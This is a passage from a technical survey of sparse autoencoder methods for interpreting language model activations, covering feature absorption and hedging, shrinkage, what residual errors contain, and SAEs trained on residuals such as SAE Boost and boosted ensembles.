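Comparing activations alone could wrongly suggest that "dog but not labrador" survived the refit. Under feature absorption, the atom $(1,0)$ fires only on plain dogs, since the labrador atom includes the dog direction. Its activations correlate perfectly with those of the old correction, but the cosine similarity of the two atoms is only 0.29, because $(1,0)$ supplies "dog" while the old correction removes excess "labrador". The stagewise labrador atom fires on exactly the same inputs as the labrador atoms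 $(0,1)$ and $(0.707, 0.707)$, but its cosine similarity is 0.96 with the first and only 0.47 with the second. A refitting test therefore has to compare contributions, meaning activation and direction together.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discovered feature absorption while studying how Gemma-2-2B identifies the first letter of a word. One SAE feature seemed to represent "starts with S" but did not activate on "short", where a feature for that word activated instead. Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than zeroing any other feature did. This effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature.

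The "short" feature therefore passes a causal test, but its effect comes from the letter direction it contains, not from anything specific to the word. Refitting will not correct this, because no atom is compensating for another's error and joint training with a sparsity penalty favors the absorbed solution. A component can thus pass the refitting test and still carry the wrong share of credit.

Changing the dictionary's size trades one distortion for the other, because hedging gets worse in narrow dictionaries and absorption gets worse in wide ones. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries hedge more. *Feature Hedging* gave the inner levels less weight in the loss, and the two distortions nearly canceled in a toy model. When the child features had different frequencies, no single weight balanced the distortions for all of them.

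SAEs with very large dictionaries may recover hierarchies better. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that activations are sparse sums of true features. It proves that a large enough dictionary then has atoms that fire on nearly the same inputs as common parents and their children. The proof requires a suitable limit on the number of active atoms and enough variation in how strongly parent and child occur. The dog example lacks that variation because every labrador is exactly $(1,1)$, so one merged atom fits them all. Fitting a labrador at $(1,2)$ would require two units of the merged atom and a negative amount of "dog", which an SAE cannot supply.

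Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms. In one case, the best atom for words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew and atoms for two-letter beginnings took over, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active atoms as the largest ones, which suggests that a tight sparsity limit was the main cause.

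Even where the firing patterns are recoverable, the directions may not be. Peng and colleagues give an identity that, in the dog example, becomes

$$(1,1) = (1+c)\,(1,0) + (-c,\,1) \quad \text{for any } c \ge 0 .$$

The dog atom can fire more strongly on labradors if the labrador atom subtracts the excess. The stagewise labrador atom has direction $(-c,1)$ with $c = 0.30$, so a perfectly trained joint dictionary could also contain it, and its slant is not evidence of a mistake. No dictionary in this family contains the "dog but not labrador" atom, because each one represents a plain dog with the dog atom alone.

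### What an optimal dictionary may leave in its residual

Dorrell's conditions show which residuals a well-trained dictionary can have. They apply to dictionary learning with a loss of squared error plus $2\lambda$ times the total activation, and they assume that the encoder finds the best activations. When atoms are plentiful, a locally optimal dictionary gains nothing from an additional atom if

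$$\|x_i - \hat x_i\|_2 \le \lambda \quad \text{for every input } i .$$

An atom that points along one input's residual, with a tiny activation $a$, reduces the squared error by about $2a$ times the residual's length and adds $2\lambda a$ in penalty. Adding the atom therefore lowers the sum of error and penalty only if the residual is longer than $\lambda$.

In the dog example, the residuals have length 0.29 for plain dogs and 0.67 for labradors. If the first atom is frozen and the second-stage penalty is between those values, only the labrador atom is worth learning. If the penalty is below 0.29, "dog but not labrador" appears as well. Whether the frozen mistake produces a spurious feature therefore depends on how strongly the second stage penalizes activation.

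Dorrell also derives a general condition for leaving a feature out of the dictionary: it can stay in the residual without distorting an existing atom if it varies widely while that atom is off. A child concept fails this condition because it is always off when its parent is. If a dictionary has a "dog" atom and no labrador atom, the optimal "dog" atom mixes in the labrador direction, even though the two directions are orthogonal. This is hedging again, so a second stage trained on the residual never receives a clean labrador signal.

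A related condition is that an optimal atom under this loss never fires only when another one does, which rules out the pair of atoms $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of features in an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and found no violations on the kind of web text used for training, though violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The absence of parent-child pairs in an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks hierarchies, because the training objective removes such pairs anyway. The theorem of Peng and colleagues does not contradict this, because its setting limits the number of active atoms without penalizing total activation, so merging a parent with its child brings no benefit.

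### Novel and refining features

Enlarging a dictionary adds atoms that may represent something new or split up what the smaller dictionary already represented. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) distinguishes these cases by "stitching" features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A feature is novel if adding it improves the reconstruction. If adding it worsens the reconstruction, the smaller SAE already covers the same information, and the feature is a refinement that should replace an old one.

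Testing every combination would take too much computation, so cosine similarity served as a shortcut. For GPT-2 small, a feature counted as novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were novel compared with an SAE with 768 features. For instance, the smaller SAE had no counterpart to a feature for the phrase "make sure".

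Many of the refinements were combinations of simpler features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of a large one and found that an "Einstein" atom decomposed into parts such as scientists, famous people and German. The second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the atoms.

Their rule gives surprising answers in the dog example. Suppose the smaller dictionary is the single tilted atom.

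- The labrador atom $(0,1)$ has a similarity of 0.29 with it, and adding it cuts the squared error on labradors from 0.45 to 0.17. It counts as novel.
- The absorbed version, $(0.707, 0.707)$, has a similarity of 0.88 and raises that error to 1.55. It counts as a refinement, although it fires on the same inputs.
- The "dog but not labrador" atom has a similarity of exactly zero and removes all the remaining error on plain dogs, so it counts as novel too.

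A component trained on a residual will usually pass such a test, because it was trained to reduce that residual. So being new relative to a frozen dictionary does not show whether the component is missing structure or a correction. Leask and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they trained each SAE independently on the full activations.

### Cases in which the criteria disagree

| Component | Refitting | Recurrence | Use |
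|---|---|---|---|
| Remnant of a shrunken coefficient | Vanishes once the shrinkage stops | Returns in every new sample | None |
| "Dog but not labrador" | Vanishes under a sparsity penalty | Returns whenever stage one tilts the same way | Removing it has an effect, but only by exposing the tilt |
| Rare feature that was truly missed | Stays | Often absent from smaller dictionaries | Yes |
| "Short", with "starts with S" absorbed | Stays | Depends on size and sparsity | Yes, but partly for the wrong concept |
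| One of many atoms along a curve | Stays as part of the set | Exact position changes | The network may use the curve but not the atom |

The first two rows show why recurrence alone is not enough. Both errors are systematic, so repeating the procedure reproduces them.

Failure to recur is weaker evidence against a rare feature than against a common one. Peng and colleagues' theorem guarantees recovery only for features that are frequent compared with the total frequency of all the features that do not fit in the dictionary. In their experiments, about 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 atoms had a match in every larger SAE, and frequent features were more likely to persist. The "make sure" feature, for example, had no match in the smaller SAE. But that SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher on inputs where the feature fired than elsewhere, compared with a rise of 0.29 for the larger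 SAE, as expected if the smaller SAE lacked the feature.

The curve is a different case because the real structure is larger than any single atom. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it cannot be split into lower-dimensional features that are independent or that never occur together. Days of the week, which GPT-2 represents in a circle, are a standard example. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describes an SAE as covering such curved shapes with flat patches.

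Eight evenly spaced atoms, used one at a time, can reconstruct points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 with an average squared error of 0.05. Sixteen atoms reduce the error to 0.013. Removing any one atom leaves a gap, so each is needed. But rotating all eight by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary, so no atom's position has special meaning. After any rotation, each old atom has a new one within 22.5 degrees, a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, so every atom would count as having recurred under a threshold of 0.7. The circle is distinct structure, and the credit belongs to the set of atoms as a whole.

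### The objection that no true decomposition exists

These definitions compare a component with what a better fit would contain. A critic can argue in four steps that this comparison has no fixed answer.

1. To say that a component corrects an error, we need a decomposition in which the error is absent.
2. Several incompatible decompositions may explain the same network equally well.
3. No further fact about the network makes one of them the true one.
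4. So whether a component corrects an error or represents structure depends only on the decomposition we choose, and the distinction is empty.

The second step has good support. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. In one example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different subnetworks reproduced its behavior perfectly, and what the neurons computed in any one of them could be interpreted in several ways. Two different algorithms also passed a strict causal test, which requires an intervention on the algorithm and the matching intervention on the network to always give the same output.

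The third step is less secure. Peng and colleagues prove that if activations are exactly sparse sums of features, and the features occur in rich enough combinations, then only one efficient dictionary describes them. Any smaller exact dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many active atoms. They acknowledge that the theorem does not show that such features exist, and strict hierarchies like dog and labrador violate its richness condition. A network may also lack a single preferred set of directions, because one part might look up facts about elephants while another reads only "size" from the same vector.

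The fourth step does not follow even if the first three are true. Several decompositions can be equally good while some components belong to none of them. The parent-and-child dictionary and the absorbed one represent labradors differently, but neither uses a correction for a plain dog. This reply relies on a preference for sparse solutions, because the stagewise dictionary is also exact. But that preference is explicit, and it determines which components survive.

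As in the regression examples, absorbed error should shrink toward zero when the earlier components improve, but distinct structure should not. Testing this prediction does not require knowing the true features.

Absorbed error and distinct structure should also respond differently to interventions. Suppose a later layer reads the labrador coordinate and ignores negative values. Removing the "dog but not labrador" contribution from a plain dog changes its vector from $(1,0)$ to $(0.916, 0.277)$. The layer now detects some labrador, so the component seems to suppress labrador facts. But adding more of the component has no effect, because it only makes the labrador coordinate negative. After a refit restores the dog atom to $(1,0)$, there is nothing left to remove. In contrast, adding the labrador direction $(0,1)$ to a plain dog makes the layer detect a labrador, and removing it from a labrador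 has the opposite effect. Both results hold whichever exact dictionary we use.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) shows that changing an activation along a chosen direction can have the intended effect on behavior by switching on a pathway that is normally dormant. One successful intervention is therefore not enough to establish how the network processed the original input, since it may only show what the network can do.

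Even after refitting and intervention, several decompositions can remain consistent with the evidence. Méloux and colleagues suggest this may be acceptable if an explanation only has to predict behavior or let people control it. On that view, "this component absorbs error" is a claim about a stated family of dictionaries and a stated training objective. Anyone who makes it should say which refit would make the component disappear.

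## What sparse autoencoders leave in the residual

A second SAE that trains on the residuals of a first one has $x - \hat x$ as its target for every activation $x$. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, model this target as a sum of three parts. Suppose an activation consists of sparse true features $w_i y_i$ (strength times direction) plus a dense remainder, and the SAE has learned imperfect versions $\hat w_i \hat y_i$ of the $m$ most common features. Then

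$$x - \hat x = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i y_i}_{\text{missing features}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\le m} \big(w_i y_i - \hat w_i \hat y_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}} .$$

A second stage finds distinct structure when it learns features the first autoencoder missed, but it may instead fit error the first autoencoder introduced. The dense part of the residual is harder to classify. It may be real structure, but a second sparse dictionary will have the same trouble representing it as the first.

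### Shrinkage

When a feature of strength $a$ lies along one atom of length 1, an SAE with a sparsity penalty minimizes $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, so the best activation is $z = a - \lambda/2$. In an example from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, so the SAE returns 1/2 instead of 1.

A second stage with the same penalty would not fit this residual, because subtracting another 1/2 would bring the activation to zero. But if two features with orthogonal atoms are both present at strength 1, each comes out at 0.5, leaving a residual of $(0.5, 0.5)$ with length 0.707. A new atom pointing midway between the two would then have an activation of $0.707 - 0.5 = 0.207$, and it would stay off when only one of the features is present. This atom looks like a feature for the combination, but it would have nothing to fit if the first stage had not shrunk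 both activations.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured shrinkage in a toy network that represents 32 known features in 8 dimensions. Bal kept each SAE's choice of active features and refitted only their strengths. In an SAE with a sparsity penalty, the strengths rose by 22.5 percent, which closed 91.2 percent of the reconstruction gap. In a TopK SAE, they fell by only 0.05 percent. Refitting strengths is not always enough, because the penalty can also worsen the directions of the encoder and the atoms.

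Newer SAE designs reduce shrinkage but don't eliminate it. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, which set activations below a learned threshold to zero instead of penalizing their size. Engels and colleagues found that these SAEs' reconstructions were still about 10 percent shorter than the original activations.

### Rare and dense features

An SAE with a limited number of atoms uses them mostly for common features. Shi and colleagues report that, on a version of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data where some features occur far more often than others, two widely used SAE designs closely matched only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions. Almost all of those directions belonged to the most frequent features. Templeton and colleagues found that the more often a chemical element, city, animal or food appears in text, the more likely an SAE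 is to learn a feature for it.

Rare features are the best case for a second stage because they are real and the first stage lacks them, but they may not reach the residual intact. If a missing feature has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with an existing atom, the encoder may activate that atom at 0.3 to reconstruct part of the feature. The residual then points 17 degrees away from the feature's true direction, and the second stage learns this shifted direction.

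Dense features have the opposite problem, because they are active on so many inputs that representing them incurs the sparsity penalty repeatedly. SAEs can still learn some of them. Dorrell discusses work by Sun and colleagues, who found that SAEs for Gemma 2 contain features active on 10 to 50 percent of inputs. These features come in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the pairs disappear when activations are allowed to be negative. This fits Dorrell's theory of data along a single line.

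No small set of atoms can capture dense structure spread over many directions. Gao and colleagues suspected that such structure explains why reconstruction error seems to level off as dictionaries grow. As a check, they trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise. By their fitted exponents, doubling the dictionary cuts the reducible error by about 3 percent on noise, compared with about a sixth on activations from GPT-2 small.

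For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained variance as $0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}$, where $N$ is the number of atoms. The fitted curve gives 31 percent at 16,384 atoms, 22 percent at about a million, and 18.6 percent for an unlimited dictionary. Shi and colleagues caution that the 18.6 percent figure is extrapolated from the curve and does not prove that any error is irreducible.

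### Curved features

Dates arranged on a circle can illustrate what a second stage would learn from the error left by eight evenly spaced atoms used one at a time. The start of January is at 0 degrees, April at 90 and July at 180. A date slightly before or after an atom leaves a residual at right angles to that atom. The residual therefore points toward April both in early January and in late June, just before the July atom.

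The second stage would learn an atom that points toward April but fires in the first three weeks of January and the last three weeks of June, and never in April. This atom would reduce the error, but it has no meaning as a date. A joint fit that could use two of the original eight atoms at a time would make this atom unnecessary, because every point on the circle is an exact mixture of two neighboring atoms.

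Dictionaries trained on real models also use many atoms to represent curved structure. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on Llama-3.1-8B in which Bhalla and colleagues found that explained variance kept rising until SAEs used far more atoms than the curved shapes had dimensions. Shi and colleagues add that curvature alone need not leave a permanent error, since more atoms can approximate a curve more closely.

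### Encoders that choose badly

An SAE's one-pass encoder may produce worse activations than its dictionary allows. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls this shortfall the amortization gap. When this happens, the residual contains structure for which the dictionary already has atoms, and a second stage might learn duplicates of them.

The encoder's contribution to the error varies. Orthogonal matching pursuit cut the error considerably in Mendoza-Smith's experiments on Pythia-70M. Engels and colleagues tried a related method, gradient pursuit, on Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, keeping the number of active features the same for each input. It reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 percent. In these SAEs, at least, most of the error does not come from encoder mistakes that gradient pursuit can correct.

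Bal found a more extreme failure in a badly trained SAE, where 17 of 22 features had a closely matching atom that never fired when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, this happened for 2 of 22. Comparing atoms with known directions would count all of these features as recovered. They end up in the residual unless other atoms make up for the ones that don't fire.

### The dark matter experiments

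Engels and colleagues measured how much of an SAE's error can be predicted from the activation itself, which does not require knowing the true features. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from a large collection of text. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the rest.

One regression predicts the error vector, and another predicts its squared length:

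$$x - \hat x \approx Bx + b, \qquad \|x - \hat x\|_2^2 \approx a^\top x + c .$$

They call the predicted vector the linear error, and whatever remains of the error the nonlinear error.

Missing features could make both regressions succeed. If they lie in directions orthogonal to everything the SAE has learned, the matrix $B$ can project the activation onto those directions. If they are also orthogonal to each other and each has a fixed strength $s_i$ when present, then each feature present adds $s_i^2$ to the squared length, and setting $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$ gives the correct squared length.

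The share of variance that a regression predicts, $R^2$, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 for the error vector, averaged over its coordinates. It fell as dictionaries grew wider or used more active features. For the error's squared length, $R^2$ ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. Wider dictionaries lowered this score too, but more active features generally raised it. Simpler predictors, such as token identity or activation length, did much worse except in the first few layers.

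Larger SAEs also mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well.

Widening the dictionary while holding the number of active features fixed reduced the linear error. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models and fell slightly in some other layers. Allowing more active features reduced the nonlinear error.

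Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part. They started from a Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 16,000 atoms and 60 active features, for which the two parts were about equally large. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each new feature from examples and then use the description to predict where else the feature would fire.

| Test | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
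|---|---|---|
| Variance the new SAE left unexplained | 54% | 59% |
| Interpretability of the new features | About 5 points higher | About 5 points lower |
| Predicting the squared length from the activation | Easier | Harder |
| Harm to the model's predictions | In proportion to its size, or slightly more | In proportion to its size |

The last row comes from adding one part of the error back to the reconstruction and measuring how much the language model's cross-entropy improved. The improvement was roughly proportional to the size of the part restored, so the nonlinear error hurts the model's predictions.

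Gradient pursuit left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. SAE reconstructions of the previous layer and of the attention and MLP outputs predicted 4 to 14 percent of that error. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50 percent, but Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading, because the nonlinear error is partly a function of that reconstruction.

They conclude that the linear error probably consists mostly of missing features and dense structure, and that the SAE itself probably introduced most of the nonlinear error. If so, a second stage should find most of its distinct structure in the linear part.

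### What the two regressions measure

According to the paper's abstract, about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of its norm can be linearly predicted. Shi and colleagues point out in their September 2026 survey that these figures measure different things and that neither shows that most of every residual is predictable.

The score for the error vector averages $R^2$ over coordinates, weighting each equally regardless of its variance. Suppose an error has two coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and a regression predicts 10 percent of the first variance and 90 percent of the second. The average $R^2$ is 0.5, but the regression predicts only 18 percent of the total variance. Apart from this problem, some of the reported scores are low, with a minimum of 0.15.

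Predicting the length of an error gives little information about its direction. Suppose an SAE makes an error of length 1 in a random direction on every medical text, and no error elsewhere. A regression that detects medical text would predict the squared length perfectly without predicting anything about the direction.

Uniform feature shrinkage, though a simpler explanation, is not the main cause of the predictable part of the error. If the SAE shrank every activation by the same proportion, the linear error would point in the same direction as the activation, and their cosine similarity would be 1. Engels and colleagues found about 0.5. Uneven shrinkage could still be a cause, because a sparsity penalty subtracts the same amount from strong and weak features, which leaves an error that is not parallel to the activation.

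### Predictable errors and unpredictable features

Even a perfect prediction would not show that a residual contains missing features. The tilted dog atom $d = (0.957, 0.290)$ leaves the residual

$$x - \hat x = (I - dd^\top)\,x = \begin{pmatrix} 0.084 & -0.277 \\ -0.277 & 0.916 \end{pmatrix} x ,$$

which is an exact linear function of the activation. Its squared length is also exactly predictable for plain dogs, labradors and inputs with no dog. Both regressions would score 1. Yet a plain dog's whole residual is an error caused by the tilt.

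Engels and colleagues assume that introduced error is not a linear function of the activation, and acknowledge that their method would otherwise underestimate it. They tested the method on artificial activations made from an SAE's own reconstructions. Their estimates of dense structure and introduced error had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90, respectively, with the amounts they had added. But they simulated introduced error as Gaussian noise, which no regression can predict, so the test could not show what happens when an atom has a systematic tilt.

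The opposite mistake is also possible, because a linear regression can fail to predict a missing feature. Suppose a network stores two rare, independent and equally common features in one dimension by giving them opposite signs, so that $x = f_1 - f_2$. An SAE with an atom only for $f_1$ leaves a residual of about $-f_2$, all of which is missing structure. The best linear prediction of that residual is $x/2$ (plus a constant), which has an $R^2$ of only about 0.5, so about half of the missing feature's variance is counted as nonlinear error.

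The linear error in this example, $(f_1 - f_2)/2$, also contains $f_1$, which the SAE had already learned. In general, the linear error is a transformed copy of the whole activation, so a new SAE trained on it may relearn features the first SAE already found, which could account for some of its advantage in interpretability. Training directly on $x - \hat x$, as a series of SAEs does, avoids this problem, but that residual still includes the tilts.

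The effect of dictionary size also doesn't show whether the linear error comes from missing features or tilted atoms. Error from missing features should shrink with width, because a wider SAE learns more of them. But Chanin and colleagues found that hedging also weakens with width, so error from tilted atoms should shrink too. The same ambiguity applies to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text only and found smaller, less linearly predictable errors than Gemma Scope's. The paper plausibly attributes the difference to linear structure that the specialized SAEs learned and the general ones missed, but atoms better aligned with the features would have a similar effect.

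Finding a recognizable concept in the residual is also weak evidence. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to detect properties such as whether a statement was true. Probes on the SAE error at first seemed more accurate than probes on the full activation, but that advantage disappeared when they fitted the probes with logistic regression instead of a poorly tuned optimizer. Even a probe that detected labradors perfectly in the tilted atom's residual, where labradors and plain dogs have opposite signs, would not show how much of that residual is a correction.

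### SAE errors and random errors

Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities far more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. This suggests that SAE errors are not harmless leftovers, and Gurnee called them pathological.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, such an error puts on average only 6.5 percent of its squared length into any given 50 dimensions. If the model is mainly sensitive to a small set of directions, most of the error has little effect on its output.

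Lee and Heimersheim therefore built random errors from the difference between two other activations, which were either real or artificial with the same means and covariances as real ones. An earlier study had used the original activation in the difference, but they avoided this because subtracting it has a large effect of its own. With the new baselines, random errors changed the predictions about as much as SAE errors did at layer 6, though the comparison varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues later wrote that the gap between SAE and random errors disappears with such a baseline, which is a stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim made.

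*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found SAE reconstructions mostly normal. When the experimenters moved one activation gradually toward another, the model's response stayed nearly flat and then rose sharply. The pattern was similar when they moved it toward an SAE reconstruction of the second activation, but there was a small, systematic shift in where the rise occurred. This shift suggests that the reconstruction had lost some information.

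SAE errors therefore seem to lie largely in directions along which activations naturally vary. Both missing features and tilted atoms would produce such errors. For example, the tilted dog atom moves the reconstruction of a plain dog partway toward a labrador, and a later layer that detects labradors would respond much more to this shift than to noise spread over hundreds of dimensions.

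## Sparse autoencoders trained on residuals

Researchers have trained SAEs on residuals in several ways, which differ in what they subtract and in what the new encoder reads.

### What each encoder reads

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, introduced SAE Boost for texts that a general-purpose SAE reconstructs badly. They freeze an SAE trained on web text, run it on texts from one domain, such as chemistry, and train a small second SAE to predict its error:

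$$\hat e = W'_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma\big(W'_{\text{enc}}\,x + b'_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|(x - \hat x) - \hat e\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that keeps only a few activations, and the final reconstruction is $\hat x + \hat e$. The target is the residual, but the encoder reads the original activation $x$. The second decoder has no bias term, so it adds nothing when none of its features fire.

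In the boosted ensembles of Gadgil and colleagues, both the target and the encoder's input are the residual. Starting from $r_0 = x$, the SAE at stage $j$ is trained to reconstruct $r_{j-1}$, and the next stage receives

$$r_j = r_{j-1} - g_j(r_{j-1}) .$$

They train eight SAEs this way, with the same sparsity setting throughout.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, work across layers instead. They choose several layers of a model and fit an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that predicts the residual stream at each chosen layer from the one before. The SAE for the later layer then reads and reconstructs what the map failed to predict:

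$$r^{(m+1)} = x^{(m+1)} - \big(A_m\,x^{(m)} + c_m\big).$$

| Design | Encoder reads | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| SAE Boost | The full activation | A frozen SAE's error on one domain |
| Boosted ensemble | What the earlier SAEs left | The same |
| ReSAE | What an affine map from an earlier layer left | The same |

Each design trains a new dictionary at every stage, whereas the matching-pursuit SAE of *From Flat to Hierarchical* uses the same dictionary throughout. ReSAE's training targets contain no errors from other SAEs, because its affine maps use the model's real activations. Its features can therefore fit the errors of an affine map but not those of an earlier dictionary.

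The encoder's input affects what a correction looks like. In the example of dates on a circle, the first SAE's residual pointed toward April in both early January and late June. An encoder that reads only the residual can't distinguish the two periods, so it learns one odd feature that fires in both. An encoder that reads the full activation can distinguish them, so it could learn two features that look like clean concepts, "early January" and "late June", even though each only adds a small correction toward April. SAE Boost's encoder reads the full activation, so a sensible firing pattern is weaker evidence of distinct structure there than in a boosted ensemble.

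### SAE Boost on specialized text

Koriagin and colleagues trained their base SAE on layer 24 of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, with about 50 features active per input. For each domain they added 1,024 features, of which about five are active at a time, and trained them on a billion tokens. They compared this with an "extended SAE", which adds 1,024 new atoms to the base dictionary itself and trains only those, and with full fine-tuning, which continues to train the whole base SAE on the new domain. The table gives explained variance, with the average number of active features in parentheses.

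| Method | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen SAE alone | 0.571 (47) | 0.455 (57) | 0.693 (56) |
| SAE Boost | 0.716 (52) | 0.725 (62) | 0.774 (61) |
| Extended SAE | 0.726 (56) | 0.741 (71) | 0.774 (64) |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.837 (50) | 0.829 (50) | 0.850 (50) |

They argue that the second SAE learns features that the first one lacked, and they have a good case. Chemistry and Russian are rare in educational English web text, so one would expect an SAE trained on that text to miss real features in both. Five extra features per input raised explained variance on chemistry by 0.145. With the reconstruction in place, the language model's cross-entropy fell from 0.935 to 0.767 on chemistry and from 4.716 to 2.060 on Russian. Gains this large from so few features suggest that the residual had a simple structure. Allowing 50 extra active features instead of five raised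 explained variance on UN debates by only another 0.024.

The new features were also selective, changing explained variance on general text by less than 1 percent. When Koriagin and colleagues attached the second SAEs for all three domains at once, explained variance on chemistry dropped only from 0.716 to 0.711. One new feature responded to oxygen in chemical contexts. The closest atoms in the base dictionary responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk, so the new feature seems unlikely to be correcting any of them.

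However, selectivity depends on long training. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, the second SAE reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31 percent. Its features evidently fired too broadly at first and damaged reconstructions from the first SAE that were already mostly accurate.

Koriagin and colleagues also scored interpretability with a language model, much as Engels and colleagues did. The new features averaged 0.75 on the detection version of the test and 0.68 on the fuzzing version, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for a sample of base features. But they tested the new features on chemistry and the base features on web text, and chemistry may be easier to describe. Scoring the base features on chemistry too would have helped to show whether this explains the gap.

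### Would ordinary training find the same features?

The extended SAE did as well as SAE Boost on UN debates and slightly better on the other two domains, though it used more active features and lost a little more on general text. So the gain does not require a separate second SAE. This comparison does not test refitting, because the extended SAE also keeps its old atoms frozen, and its new atoms have to fit what the old ones leave. The main difference is that old and new atoms compete to be active in a single dictionary, and Koriagin and colleagues suspect that this competition explains the loss on general text.

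Full fine-tuning lets the old atoms change. On chemistry, it explained 0.837 of the variance with 50 active features, far more than SAE Boost did with 52, but explained variance on general text fell from 0.719 to 0.448. Much of the error that SAE Boost leaves on chemistry therefore disappears once the old atoms can change. Koriagin and colleagues did not report whether the fine-tuned dictionary contains the features that SAE Boost found, which we would need to know to apply the refitting criterion.

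An earlier LessWrong post, *domain specific saes*, comes closer to answering this. Using school and college textbooks on subjects such as biology and physics, it compares three SAEs on the small model Gemma 2B: one trained on the residuals of a general SAE, one trained directly on the textbooks, and the general SAE after fine-tuning. The last two each recovered slightly more of the lost cross-entropy than the one trained on residuals.

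The fine-tuned SAE did this without finding new features. Its atoms, and especially its encoder directions, changed so little that the same texts still activated each feature most strongly. The post describes the old features as having become very slightly more about physics. Small adjustments to existing atoms thus improved the model's predictions as much as a set of new atoms did.

That result has two possible explanations. The general SAE's atoms may have been slightly wrong for textbook language, in which case fine-tuning corrected them and the residual-trained SAE learned to compensate for their errors. Alternatively, the physics features may have been missing, and fine-tuning spread their directions thinly over many old atoms, which is feature hedging. In either case, fine-tuning would make the old atoms slightly more about physics.

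The residual-trained SAE's features were rarer in ordinary web text and less similar to the general SAE's atoms than those of the SAE trained directly on the textbooks. Two raters scored random features for how specific they were to the subject, without knowing which SAE each came from, and tended to score the residual-trained features higher. They also marked 22 of the 200 residual-trained features as particularly "nice", compared with 7 from the other SAE.

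This blind test is the best evidence that subtracting the general SAE's output leaves more room for specialized concepts. A direct SAE has to use atoms for verbs and punctuation, which the general SAE already covers. But the raters judged features by what they responded to, so a correction needed only in physics texts could also get a high score, because it would fire only in those texts.

### Low similarity to the first dictionary

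Koriagin and colleagues found that SAE Boost's features have lower cosine similarity to the base atoms than the extended SAE's new features do, and they take this as evidence of novelty. However, subtracting the first SAE's reconstruction produces much of this effect by itself. The subtraction leaves little of an active atom's direction in the residual, so a new atom tends to be nearly orthogonal to the active one, just as the pure correction "dog but not labrador" was orthogonal to the tilted dog atom.

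In the extended SAE, new and old atoms share a limited number of active slots. A new atom can sometimes improve the fit by replacing an old one, but only if it resembles the old one. The extended SAE's new atoms may therefore be more similar to the old ones because of how the two methods choose active features, rather than because of what the methods discovered.

High similarity between new and old atoms would be more informative than low similarity. Shrinkage leaves a residual that points along the old atoms, so a new atom that closely matches an old one suggests that the second stage is restoring strength that the first stage removed. Finding few close matches makes this kind of error absorption less likely, but does not rule out tilted atoms.

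### Eight SAEs in a row

Gadgil and colleagues compared boosting with two alternatives that have the same number of features. Naive bagging averages the outputs of eight SAEs, each trained on the full activations from different random starting weights. The "expanded SAE" is one SAE with eight times as many atoms, which they aimed to train to have as many active features as the boosted ensemble. The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma 2-2B. The numbers of active features are calculated from the published fractions, and stability measures how closely the features from one training run match those from other runs.

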